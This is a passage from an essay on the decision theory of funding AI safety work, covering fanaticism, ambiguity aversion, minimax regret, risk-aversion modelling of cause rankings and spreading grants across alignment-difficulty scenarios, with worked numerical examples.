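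These problems are real, but they don't make fanaticism attractive. They show that every consistent view has some consequence that nearly everyone dislikes. A funder can reasonably use expected value as a guide in ordinary cases without betting everything on a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest way to avoid being swayed by tiny chances of enormous rewards is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, presents this as a response to cases like Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you an astronomical reward. If you ignore the minute chance that he is telling the truth, you keep your wallet.

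Any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities is somewhat arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it can depend on how finely you divide up the possibilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster might consist of a thousand different scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who assesses the scenarios separately and ignores any chance of one in a million or less will ignore the whole danger. Kosonen (2022) also examines money pumps, sequences of individually acceptable choices that leave a person worse off for certain, and finds that one of them is a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

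Facing a long series of choices is another reason to use expected value, but only up to a point. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a large series of decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. The fifty long shots above show why this is appealing. But Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that the older long-run arguments fail, partly because they assume an infinite series of choices, which nobody faces. The difference between a finite and an infinite series matters most when the odds of success are tiny. A funder who made a million independent bets, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of even one success.

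### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Christian Tarsney's own argument uses stochastic dominance, and depends on neither a long run nor a cut-off chosen by hand. One option dominates another if its chance of reaching each level of goodness is at least as high, and its chance of reaching some level is higher. Preferring the dominant option requires no particular attitude to risk, since everyone should want a higher chance of better results.

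A long shot doesn't dominate a sure thing when you look only at what each one adds, because the sure thing is more likely to add something. Tarsney's insight is that this can change once you count the rest of the world. Nobody knows how much good the universe contains apart from their own action. Suppose that this uncertainty spans the value of about a billion lives. Saving one life for certain lifts the world over a given total only if everything else falls less than one life short of it, and the chance of that is at most around one in a billion. An astronomically large success would lift the world over that total from almost any starting point. If the chance of success is well above one in a billion, the gamble gives the better chance of reaching every total, high or low. (The argument also requires that extremely good and extremely bad totals don't become improbable too quickly.)

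*Exceeding Expectations* works through examples with far less uncertainty, where the agent is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of its expected value. One option has a 50% chance of losing one life and some chance of saving two. Expected value favours this option if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and dominance requires it above 25.2%. If the option could save 2,000 lives instead, the threshold is 0.025% for expected value and about 0.3% for dominance, which is twelve times as high. The two rules therefore differ much more when an option's value depends on a small chance of a huge prize than they do for ordinary gambles.

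Tarsney puts the threshold for real choices at one in a billion or lower, because he thinks the true uncertainty about the world's total value is much larger than a billion lives. Above the threshold, even a very cautious person should gamble on an astronomical payoff rather than save one life for certain. Far below it, at odds like 1 in 10³⁰, neither option dominates, and saving the one life is permissible.

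In Tarsney's theory, uncertainty about distant galaxies can affect where a donor should send $2,000, which may seem odd. Beckstead and Thomas count that kind of dependence against timid theories, but Tarsney argues that dominance is far more secure than anyone's intuitions about strange gambles. His argument seems right for someone who cares about the total good in the world, but a donor who cares mainly about the difference they make can reject it at its first step. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position, that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme gambles and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

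### Whether AI safety is that kind of gamble

The chance that a safety project works is different from the chance that it prevents a catastrophe. The hypothetical long shot has a 2% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, so its chance of preventing one is 1 in 5,000. The steady grant has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, so its chance of preventing one is about 1 in 11,000.

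By this measure, the "safe" grant is less likely than the ambitious one to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities of preventing a catastrophe should drop the safe grant first, so fear of fanaticism is no reason to prefer modest safety work to ambitious safety work.

There is also a limit to how large the prize can be. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the most that any project can do is remove all of it, which is 1,000 basis points. To beat the steady grant's 0.9, a project needs at least a 1-in-1,100 chance of total success, and no grander promise can make up for worse odds. Even if real steady grants achieve only a thousandth as much, the cut-off is about one in a million, nowhere near one in a trillion. (A project meant to make a surviving civilisation vastly better, rather than to help it survive, escapes this limit and deserves more suspicion.)

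The objection has more force when a donor compares AI safety with a sure good such as preventing malaria. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that such choices involve small differences in probability, not small probabilities. Catastrophe and survival may both be quite likely, and a donation slightly shifts the odds between them, as one vote does in a close election. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes wouldn't ignore a 10% chance of catastrophe. To count against the donation, the rule would have to ignore small changes in that chance. Tarsney shows that always favouring a sure improvement over a small enough change in probability leads to circular preferences, unless one gives up other principles that are hard to deny.

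The size of the change in probability depends on whose money we count. AI safety funders will spend roughly $2 billion in 2026. Suppose all of it together cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is a more cautious assumption than the invented grants would imply. Few people would call that negligible, since it saves an expected 80 million of the people now alive. A donor who gives $2,000 supplies a millionth of the money and on average cuts the probability by 1 in 100 million, which many people would consider too small to matter.

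In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers whether a donor's tiny chance of making a difference is a reason to ignore the far future. Kosonen argues that donors should look at their collective chance, which is large enough to count. A sceptic can object that each donor controls only their own donation, not the collective chance. But if the $2 billion as a whole makes a difference, at least some of its parts must too. A million donors who each round their own effect down to zero would together give up the full percentage point.

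In Dyson's Wager, $2,000 saves one life for certain. On these figures, the single donor's chance of 1 in 100 million is ten times Tarsney's threshold for gambling instead of saving that life. The same is true for a foundation with $10 million, because its effect on the risk and the number of lives it could save for certain both grow 5,000-fold. This thin margin disappears if the field's work cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, or if survival has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to the astronomically good future that the argument needs. It widens if our uncertainty about the rest of the world is much greater than a billion lives, as Tarsney believes. Nobody has measured any of these quantities well, so a cautious donor could still reasonably choose the malaria nets.

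## The case for caution about harm and unknown odds

A funder can accept a high chance of failure and still distrust many of the largest bets in AI safety. Someone who puts $10 on a single number at roulette will probably lose, but they know the odds exactly and can't lose more than $10. With ambitious AI safety projects, the chances of success are usually guesses, and some projects could raise the risk of catastrophe. Variance doesn't measure how unreliable those guesses are or whether a project could do harm.

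Safety work can backfire in ordinary ways. Research that makes models easier to control may also make them more capable. A new test may miss a dangerous behaviour and give the developer false confidence. Independent checks would catch some of these errors, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person did the coding, so this shows at most that such checks are probably uncommon.

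### Why people prefer known odds

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made the dislike of unknown odds famous in 1961 with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but you don't know how many are red. You name a colour, draw a ball, and win $100 if it matches. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they bet on.

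No single set of probabilities can explain this preference. If you prefer the first urn when betting on red, you must think the chance of drawing red from the second is below 50%, and if you also prefer it when betting on black, you must think the same about black. But the two chances have to add up to 100%. These people dislike the unknown odds themselves, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

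Ambiguity aversion goes further than the shrinkage discussed earlier. A funder who shrinks a noisy estimate then uses the corrected average like any other. An ambiguity-averse funder lowers its rating of the project again because the odds are still unknown after the correction.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that you can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to name. You then have a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. This works for urns, but a foundation can't do the same because it has no way to bet on a project's failure.

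It is also unclear whether ambiguity aversion is separate from risk aversion. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck lists at least three approaches to ambiguity, and on one of them, ambiguity aversion reduces to risk aversion about outcomes. If that approach is right, a funder who is indifferent to risk has no further reason to mind unknown odds.

### Weighing the best and worst estimates

Suppose the foundation can't settle on a chance of success for the long shot, and thinks that anything from 0.2% to 4% fits the evidence. Success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 100 basis points, so the expected value lies somewhere between 0.2 and 4 basis points. The α-maxmin rule turns this range into a single figure:

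value = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

Here α is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the funder puts on a project's lowest expected value. When α is 1, the funder judges every project only by that value, which is the maxmin rule.

Under this formula, the long shot is worth 4 − 3.8α. If the steady grant's odds are known, its value stays at 0.9, so it is worth more than the long shot when α is above about 0.82.

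An α of 0.82 is very pessimistic. Suppose someone uses the same formula for Ellsberg's second urn and thinks it could contain any number of winning balls from 0 to 100. Their chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so they treat the bet as a chance of 1 − α, or 0.18. They would turn down this urn for one that they knew held only 19 winning balls in 100. Few people dislike unknown odds that much, so even someone quite averse to ambiguity can still favor a long shot that can't do harm.

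Possible harm makes a bigger difference. The two-sided grant had a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 40 basis points and a 5% chance of raising it by 20. If the chance of harm could be anything from 0% to 25%, the grant's expected value is between −1 and 4 basis points.

| Grant | Range of expected value | Value at α = 0.5 | At α = 0.9 | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady grant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
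| Long shot | 0.2 to 4 | 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Two-sided grant | −1 to 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The two-sided grant ranked first when the foundation trusted its best guesses. Now it ranks below the long shot at any α above 0, below the steady grant once α passes 0.62, and below doing nothing once α passes 0.8.

One obvious weakness of the formula, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise in *Tough enough?*, is that it gives the most extreme estimates too much influence. One foundation might think the long shot's chance of success is probably around 0.4%, and another might think it is probably around 3%. If neither can rule out anything between 0.2% and 4%, the formula gives them the same answer. That answer also depends on the ends of the range, which are themselves guesses. Under the formula, a foundation that can't rule out a 10% chance of success should prefer the long shot until α reaches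 0.93.

### Regret and good-enough results

Another cautious rule is minimax regret, which limits how much a funder could lose by choosing wrongly. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result possible there. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to rank emissions policies when experts disagree about how likely each model is to be right. As its title indicates, caution about the models in that case favours cutting emissions more and sooner.

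Minimising maximum regret can also favour long shots. If the long shot's true chance of success is 0.2%, a foundation that chose it loses 0.7 basis points compared with the steady grant. If the true chance is 4%, a foundation that chose the steady grant loses 3.1 basis points compared with the long shot. The long shot therefore has the smaller maximum regret, although the maxmin rule favours the steady grant on the same figures. So "play it safe under uncertainty" doesn't tell a funder which grant to choose until the funder decides whether to avoid poor results or missed opportunities.

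Minimax regret also gives strange results when a new option is added. With the two-sided grant on the list, the regrets in basis points are as follows:

| True odds | Steady grant | Long shot | Two-sided grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for both risky grants | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good for the long shot only | 3.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Good for the two-sided grant only | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Bad for both | 0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
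| Largest regret | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5 |

The steady grant now has the smallest maximum regret, so if the foundation wants to minimize its maximum regret, it should switch from the long shot to the steady grant. That switch is hard to defend, because the only reason for it is that the foundation has received a third proposal, which it is going to reject.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a third approach, robust satisficing. It comes from researchers who study decisions under "deep uncertainty", where analysts can list several plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood. A robustly satisfactory option does well enough across a wide range of those futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

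The approach is associated with Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who run computer simulations of a policy under many different assumptions. In one study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mix of the two, starting from 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. The mix could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned something by adopting them. This is more useful than just naming the best policy, because a government can check whether the conditions hold.

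Which of the invented grants qualifies depends mostly on how much the foundation considers good enough. If it wants at least 0.5 basis points, the steady grant always qualifies, and the long shot qualifies only if its chance of success is at least 0.5%. Raising the minimum to 1 basis point rules out the steady grant, and the long shot then needs at least a 1% chance of success.

Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that robustness reintroduces probabilities. Saying that the long shot is good enough on "most" estimates requires a way to count the estimates. Chances of 1% or more make up 79% of the range from 0.2% to 4% if it is measured in percentage points, but only 46% if every doubling counts equally. Choosing between those measures is much like choosing how likely each estimate is. They think the worry may be answerable, and they defend "good enough" by comparing it to approval voting, in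 which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable. Each probability estimate is like a voter, and the project with the broadest approval wins. But they concede that nobody can yet check whether the method leads to better results over the long run.

Its most practical use may be improving the options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a flood wall, where a first comparison across many futures can lead planners to a design they hadn't considered. A foundation could treat the two-sided grant the same way. If the team could remove the chance of harm without losing any of the benefit, perhaps by letting outside experts review its results before publication, the grant's expected value would rise from 3 to 4 basis points, and the range that made it look so bad would disappear.

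### Choosing a safety rule before knowing what works

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a detailed model of AI safety. In the model, a regulator must set how an AI company divides its computing power, which starts at 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Gan assumes that if nothing changes, AI will take 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

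More safety research leaves less for the other two uses. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no capability milestone can be delayed by more than a year. The regulator must choose fixed shares without knowing how safety research works, and Gan considers 13 possibilities. For example, safety research may be more or less productive, or its findings may only partly carry over to stronger models. It may also have spillover, meaning it speeds up capability research.

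Regret here is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than it would be under the best fixed shares chosen by someone who knew which possibility was true. The rule with the smallest maximum regret leaves capability research at 50%, raises safety to 14.5% and gives customers the rest. Six of the 13 cases show the pattern.

| How safety research works | Risk with no change | Risk under the rule | Regret (percentage points) |
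|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Danger continues at full strength afterwards | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Spillover into capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Spillover, and safety work scales with computing power | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

The productivity of safety research greatly affects the chance of catastrophe but doesn't change what the regulator should do. The best choice does depend on spillover, meaning whether safety work also advances capabilities, even though spillover hardly changes the risk under the rule. If there is spillover, moving computing power to safety work causes less delay and customers lose less, so the regulator could have justified moving more. Finding out in advance whether there is spillover would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points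 to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged.

The paper's most useful lesson for funders seems to be that unknown odds matter to a decision only if learning them could change it. A foundation may not need to know whether a project will cut the risk by 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points, but a modest study of whether the project could make models more dangerous might be worth paying for.

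The numbers deserve little weight. Gan takes the 75% from one group's scenario and assumes how the danger grows with capability. The model also requires the regulator to keep the shares constant, although spending more on safety early and less later would lower the baseline risk to 51%. Low regret also doesn't mean safety. If danger continues at full strength, the rule has no regret because every available rule leaves catastrophe almost certain.

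### How caution changes the ranking of projects

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has compared the effects of several kinds of caution on actual causes. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 study, Laura Duffy estimates the value of work on existential risk, animal welfare and global health. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's future.)

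Duffy models two existential risk projects. The "risky" one has a larger expected effect than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have any effect, and it is less certain whether that effect would be good or bad. Each project has a near-term version, with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years, and a long-term version, with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The study then applies three broad kinds of risk aversion. Someone who wants to avoid the worst gives extra weight to bad outcomes for the world. Someone with difference-making risk aversion dislikes the risk that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. Someone with ambiguity aversion gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates when the probabilities are uncertain.

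The study models difference-making in three ways because it isn't obvious what counts as a difference. In one model, any change in the probability of catastrophe counts, and ambiguity aversion is applied to the estimates of that change. In the other two, a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One of these weights outcomes by their rank from worst to best, and the other by how bad they are.

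The scores below are from the updated table of November 2023. A score of 3 means a value of 1,000 units per $1,000 spent, a score of 4 means 10,000, and so on. A score of −3 means a loss of 1,000 units. The units differ between attitudes, so the scores are best compared along a row.

| Attitude to risk | Long-term risky | Long-term conservative | Near-term risky | Near-term conservative | Cage-free campaigns | Malaria nets |
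|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Avoid the worst | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Avoid the worst, higher ambiguity aversion | −4.2 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in probability, lower ambiguity aversion | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Change in probability, higher ambiguity aversion | −5.1 | 4.4 | −3.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
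| Catastrophe prevented, weighted by rank | −5.3 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Catastrophe prevented, weighted by size | −5.4 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

For a risk-neutral donor, the long-term risky project is about two and a half times as good as the conservative one. It is ahead by the same margin for a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes but is not averse to ambiguity. With the lower level of ambiguity aversion, the conservative project is about eight times as good as the risky one. With the higher level, the risky project does more harm than good, while the conservative one loses roughly a third of its value. Under the two strictest difference-making models, both projects are worse than doing nothing.

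The effect extends beyond existential risk. Duffy also models a campaign for road safety laws that has about a 24% chance of succeeding and, on average, does as much good as malaria nets. Low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts the campaign's value relative to the nets by at least half.

### What turns a project negative

In a companion report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy compared twelve versions of a $100 million project, counting only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of them are useful to compare because they have almost the same expected value, about 7 basis points per $1 billion.

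The first project has a 90% chance of having an effect, and a 90% chance that any effect is good. The second has only a 20% chance of having an effect and a 55% chance that any effect is good, but success would cut the risk ten times as much. Each has a 9% chance of raising the risk, but at worst the first raises it by 9 basis points per $1 billion and the second by 150. For a risk-neutral donor, both score 2.9. With higher ambiguity aversion, the first scores 2.8 and the second −2.6.

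In this model, doubt about whether a project's effect would be good wasn't enough on its own to bring the project below zero. Versions with a 90% chance of having an effect but only a 55% chance that it was good stayed above zero at both levels of ambiguity aversion. The projects that fell below zero had both a low chance of any effect and serious doubt about whether it would be good.

Existential risk projects do much worse under the two strictest models. Duffy describes a donor who would give up saving 10 people for certain only if the alternative had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor would need 1%. Under the rank-weighted model, a donor this cautious wouldn't support any of the existential risk projects in the main study.

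Suppose the donor treats a chance *p* of a good result as if it were *p*^1.31, which fits the 3% answer. The invented long shot's 1-in-5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe then counts as about 1 in 70,000, while a small chance of causing one counts as about 1.3 times its true size. So if the long shot had even a 1-in-90,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the donor would rather do nothing. Very little AI safety work, whether modest or ambitious, could pass that test. Whether donors should care so much about their own record is a separate question.

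Duffy says that many of the inputs are guesses and that the results depend on them. The study defines its risky project as one that might well make things worse, so it provides no evidence that ambitious projects in general are harmful. Ambiguity aversion alone would never push the value of an ambitious project that can't backfire, like the invented long shot, below zero. But the inputs aren't biased against existential risk work either. The companion report assumes that every project does good on average and that a backfire is never larger than the success would have been, and both assumptions may be false for real projects.

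It also suggests that the effects assumed for the invented grants are far too large. The steady grant's 0.9 basis points per $10 million equals 90 per $1 billion, and Duffy rates a project that achieves 72 as implausible. Dividing all three grants' effects by the same number would not change their ranking.

The case for caution is conditional but fairly robust. If a project has a substantial chance of doing large harm, and nobody knows that chance well, a moderate dislike of ambiguity can outweigh a higher expected value. Much stronger pessimism is needed to outweigh it when the only unknown is whether the project will work.

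### When caution rules out everything

Worst-case reasoning can count against even projects that seem safe. Better safety tests might reassure a company enough that it releases a dangerous model. If the steady grant could have as much as a 10% chance of raising the risk by 10 basis points in this way, its lowest expected value falls from 0.9 to −0.1, and under the maxmin rule it is better to keep the money. Few people could rule out that possibility by reading a proposal. At the highest level of size-weighted risk aversion that Duffy tested, even cage-free campaigns for hens, which were among the most reliable projects in the study, came out worse than doing nothing.

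Worst-case standards make more sense for claims about AI systems than for grants. Navaie argues that good average performance can't establish that a system is safe, because even a 0.1% failure rate could include a catastrophic one. A developer who can't meet the standard can hold the model back, but a funder who withholds a grant has no similar assurance that the world will be safer for it.

The danger from AI remains if a foundation keeps its $10 million. As Duffy points out, leaving a chance of catastrophe unaddressed is itself risky for anyone who wants to avoid terrible outcomes. The α-maxmin calculations above leave out this risk because they measure each grant against doing nothing, which they set at zero. This makes inaction look like the only option without ambiguity, even though its consequences are among the most uncertain.

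Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 50%, and nobody knows which. The long shot is useless if the chance is 1%, but cuts the risk by an expected 4 basis points if it is 50%. The steady grant cuts the risk by 0.9 basis points in either case. A funder who fears achieving nothing chooses the steady grant. A funder who fears the worst state of the world is also being cautious, but chooses the long shot, because in the 50% case it leaves the risk at 49.96%, while the steady grant leaves it at 49.991%.

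More permissive rules avoid forbidding everything, but they can permit too much. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss one on which an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value on every estimate that fits the evidence. Since the long shot could be worth anything from 0.2 to 4 basis points, neither it nor the steady grant has a higher expected value on every estimate. Both are therefore acceptable, and the rule doesn't help the foundation choose between them.

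### Effects that nobody can predict

The most serious problem for this kind of caution is that safe projects have unknown consequences too. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of unknown consequences. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries from now, but you have no more reason to expect a good result from this than a bad one, so it seems fair to ignore it. Malaria nets are a harder case. They save lives and may change population growth, which could in turn affect economies, politics and the environment. There are serious reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others to be bad, and no obvious way to weigh them up.

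The steady grant has the same problem. Better tests might lead governments to regulate AI, or to decide that regulation is unnecessary. Better tests might also slow down a careful company and let a careless one take the lead. The grant has a 90% chance of improving the tests, but the effects of that improvement are uncertain.

Ambiguity aversion can give unstable rankings when grants have unpredictable long-run effects. Suppose that each grant also has such effects, equivalent to anything from raising the risk by 50 basis points to cutting it by 50. With α at 0.9, the steady grant still beats the long shot by 0.32 basis points, though both are now worth about −40. But if the steady grant's range is 51 in each direction, the long shot wins by 0.48. The ranking then depends on a 2% difference between two numbers that nobody could estimate that precisely.

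Anthony DiGiovanni took the point further in a series of essays in 2025. He argues that we are unaware of many ways our actions could affect the distant future, so any precise estimate of an action's total value is arbitrary. If so, a person who cares impartially about everyone, including those in the far future, may have no grounds for ranking one project above another.

Many funders will find this argument impossible to act on, and it may prove too much, since it applies to almost any large-scale attempt to do good. But funders can't apply it selectively. A foundation that accepts the argument has no impartial reason to prefer the steady grant to the long shot, or to make either grant rather than keep its money. A foundation that rejects it must be willing to rely on rough judgements about the long-run effects of better safety tests. It then needs a reason to trust those judgements but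 not equally rough ones about whether an ambitious project will work.

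## The case for spreading effort across possible futures

A foundation that has to rely on rough judgements about the future can still avoid relying on just one. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, how soon AI will outperform people at most work, or how governments will react. On the portfolio view, the field should fund work suited to several answers to each question, knowing that much of it will prove useless. No single project has to help in every future, as long as the projects together cover the plausible ones.

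### Different work for different futures

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is an early statement of this view. Safety researchers were trying to make systems safe before anyone had designed them, so they had to guess what those systems would be like. If future AI resembles present AI, they can learn a lot by testing existing systems, but if it doesn't, deriving safety properties from first principles may work better. Researchers in industry tended to expect more resemblance than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment.

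Krakovna argued that, from a portfolio perspective, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so she considered it quite useful. The test is incomplete because it leaves out how likely an assumption is and how much the research would achieve if the assumption held. She also suggested that somebody should study the safety of less popular types of AI, such as agents trained by evolution strategies, which improve a system by trying random variations. The leading systems of 2026 grew out of language models instead, so that work would probably have had little effect. Her suggestion may still have been sensible in 2017, when nobody knew which approach would succeed.

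In 2023, Anthropic divided possible futures into three scenarios by how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are nearly good enough. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and researchers can help most by gathering evidence of this and raising the alarm.

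Policy work can also be general or specialised. Rules that make AI companies disclose more about their systems would help in many futures. Methods for checking that countries are honouring a treaty to pause AI development would be vital if governments negotiated one, but nearly worthless if the United States and China were at war. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a treaty becomes possible, and that the checking methods would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 basis points, while disclosure rules would cut it by 1 basis point in any future. Although the checking methods would be useless in 80% of cases, they have the higher expected value, at 1.6 basis points against 1.

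Some of the uncertainty disappears with time. If AI overtakes people before 2029, Donald Trump will probably still be the US president, Xi Jinping will probably still lead China, and the developer will probably be one of a few already well-known companies. Work that depends on a very different government by then covers a future that is no longer likely.

### Why diminishing returns justify spreading

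Uncertainty about the future isn't enough to justify spreading money. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy, a 30% chance that it is intermediate and a 10% chance that it is hard. Each scenario needs its own kind of work, which is useless in the other two, and $1 million of the right work always does one unit of good. A foundation that spends $10 million on the easy scenario does 6 units of good in expectation. If it splits the money 60:30:10, it does only 4.6. With constant returns, a funder who wants the highest expected value should put everything on one scenario, in this case the easy one, despite a 40% chance of wasting all the money.

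The answer changes if returns diminish. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a scenario adds the same amount of good. The good done is then proportional to the logarithm of the spending. If the foundation spends *a*, *b* and *c* million dollars on the three scenarios, its expected value is proportional to:

0.6 ln *a* + 0.3 ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 10

An extra dollar adds 0.6/*a* in the easy scenario, 0.3/*b* in the intermediate one and 0.1/*c* in the hard one. If these amounts were unequal, the foundation could do more good by moving a dollar from the scenario where it adds least to the one where it adds most. They are equal only when *a* = 6, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so the best split matches the probabilities.

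The logarithm describes the returns to spending, not the funder's attitude to risk, and this foundation is still choosing the highest expected value. A foundation that wanted to be sure of achieving something might also split its money 60:30:10 when returns are constant, but it would give up 23% of its expected value.

Splitting money this way doesn't require precise probabilities. If the true probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, a foundation that splits its money 60:30:10 loses the equivalent of about 9% of its budget. Even a foundation that gave each scenario a third, without trying to judge the probabilities, would lose only about 18% if the true figures were 60%, 30% and 10%.

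The pure logarithm exaggerates the case for spreading, however. It makes the first dollar in any scenario infinitely valuable, so every scenario gets some money, however unlikely it is. A more realistic formula replaces ln *x* with ln(1 + *x*/*h*), where *h* is the amount of spending at which an extra dollar does half as much good as the first. The best split of $10 million then depends on *h*:

| Value of *h* | Easy (60%) | Intermediate (30%) | Hard (10%) |
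|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | $6.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| $1 million | $6.8 million | $2.9 million | $0.3 million |
| $5 million | $8.3 million | $1.7 million | $0 |
| $10 million or more | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

Nobody has measured *h* for AI safety, but some evidence suggests that good projects are scarce in some areas. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving, reports "many critical gaps" for which the funder has received no good applications. Filling these gaps means working out what the field needs and finding people to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing incoming proposals. A funder short of staff may therefore be unable to cover every scenario well, even if it has the money.

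Returns can also increase at first. If a new line of research needs $5 million before it produces anything, $10 million can support at most two such lines. Giving the hard scenario its 10% share would then waste $1 million.

Spreading has a further advantage when one success is enough. Two projects might each have a 50% chance of producing a working safeguard. If they depend on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, the chance of getting at least one safeguard is 50%. If they are independent, it is 75%, although the average number of successes is one in both cases. When a second safeguard adds nothing, the independent pair is therefore worth 50% more, even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

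### What a single donor should do

A field can diversify without every donor doing so. Suppose funders split the roughly $2 billion they will spend on AI safety in 2026 so that 70% goes to the easy scenario, 20% to the intermediate one and 10% to the hard one. With logarithmic returns and the same probabilities as before, the intermediate scenario should get 30%, and an extra dollar does the most good there until it has received another $200 million. A donor with $10,000 should therefore give all of it to that scenario, and so should a foundation with $10 million.

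The donor has to know what others are about to do. If many donors noticed the same gap and together moved $500 million into it, an extra dollar would then do less good there than in either of the other scenarios. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, supplies about half of the field's money, so it can't treat the field's allocation as decided by others and has to spread its own grants.

Like small donors, researchers and students choosing what to work on don't need to hedge against being wrong about alignment, as long as others are making different bets.

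Funders who read the same essays and trust the same advisers will tend to overlook the same projects. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, so a mistake in its view of the future could affect much more than its own grants. As money becomes more plentiful, overlooking a whole category of useful work may become a worse mistake than funding a few bad projects.

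One remedy, mentioned by Krakovna, is to reject weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. Another is to give small budgets to many independent grantmakers with different backgrounds, who can back ideas that a central committee would find hard to defend. But independence makes harmful projects harder to stop. If twenty grantmakers consider the same harmful proposal, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fund it.

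### Where effort can change the outcome

Dividing money among scenarios in proportion to their probability makes sense only if good work is equally valuable in each, and it probably isn't. If alignment is easy, humanity will probably avoid catastrophe whatever funders do, and if it is close to impossible, their money may not help. So some people argue that funders should concentrate on futures where the outcome is in doubt.

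A common model of this is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Let *q* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so that the odds are *q*/(1 − *q*), and assume that each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor. The slope of the curve is then proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). This product is 0.25 when *q* is 50% and 0.0099 when *q* is 1% or 99%, so a little extra effort raises *q* about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme.

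A project large enough to double the odds would have these effects:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

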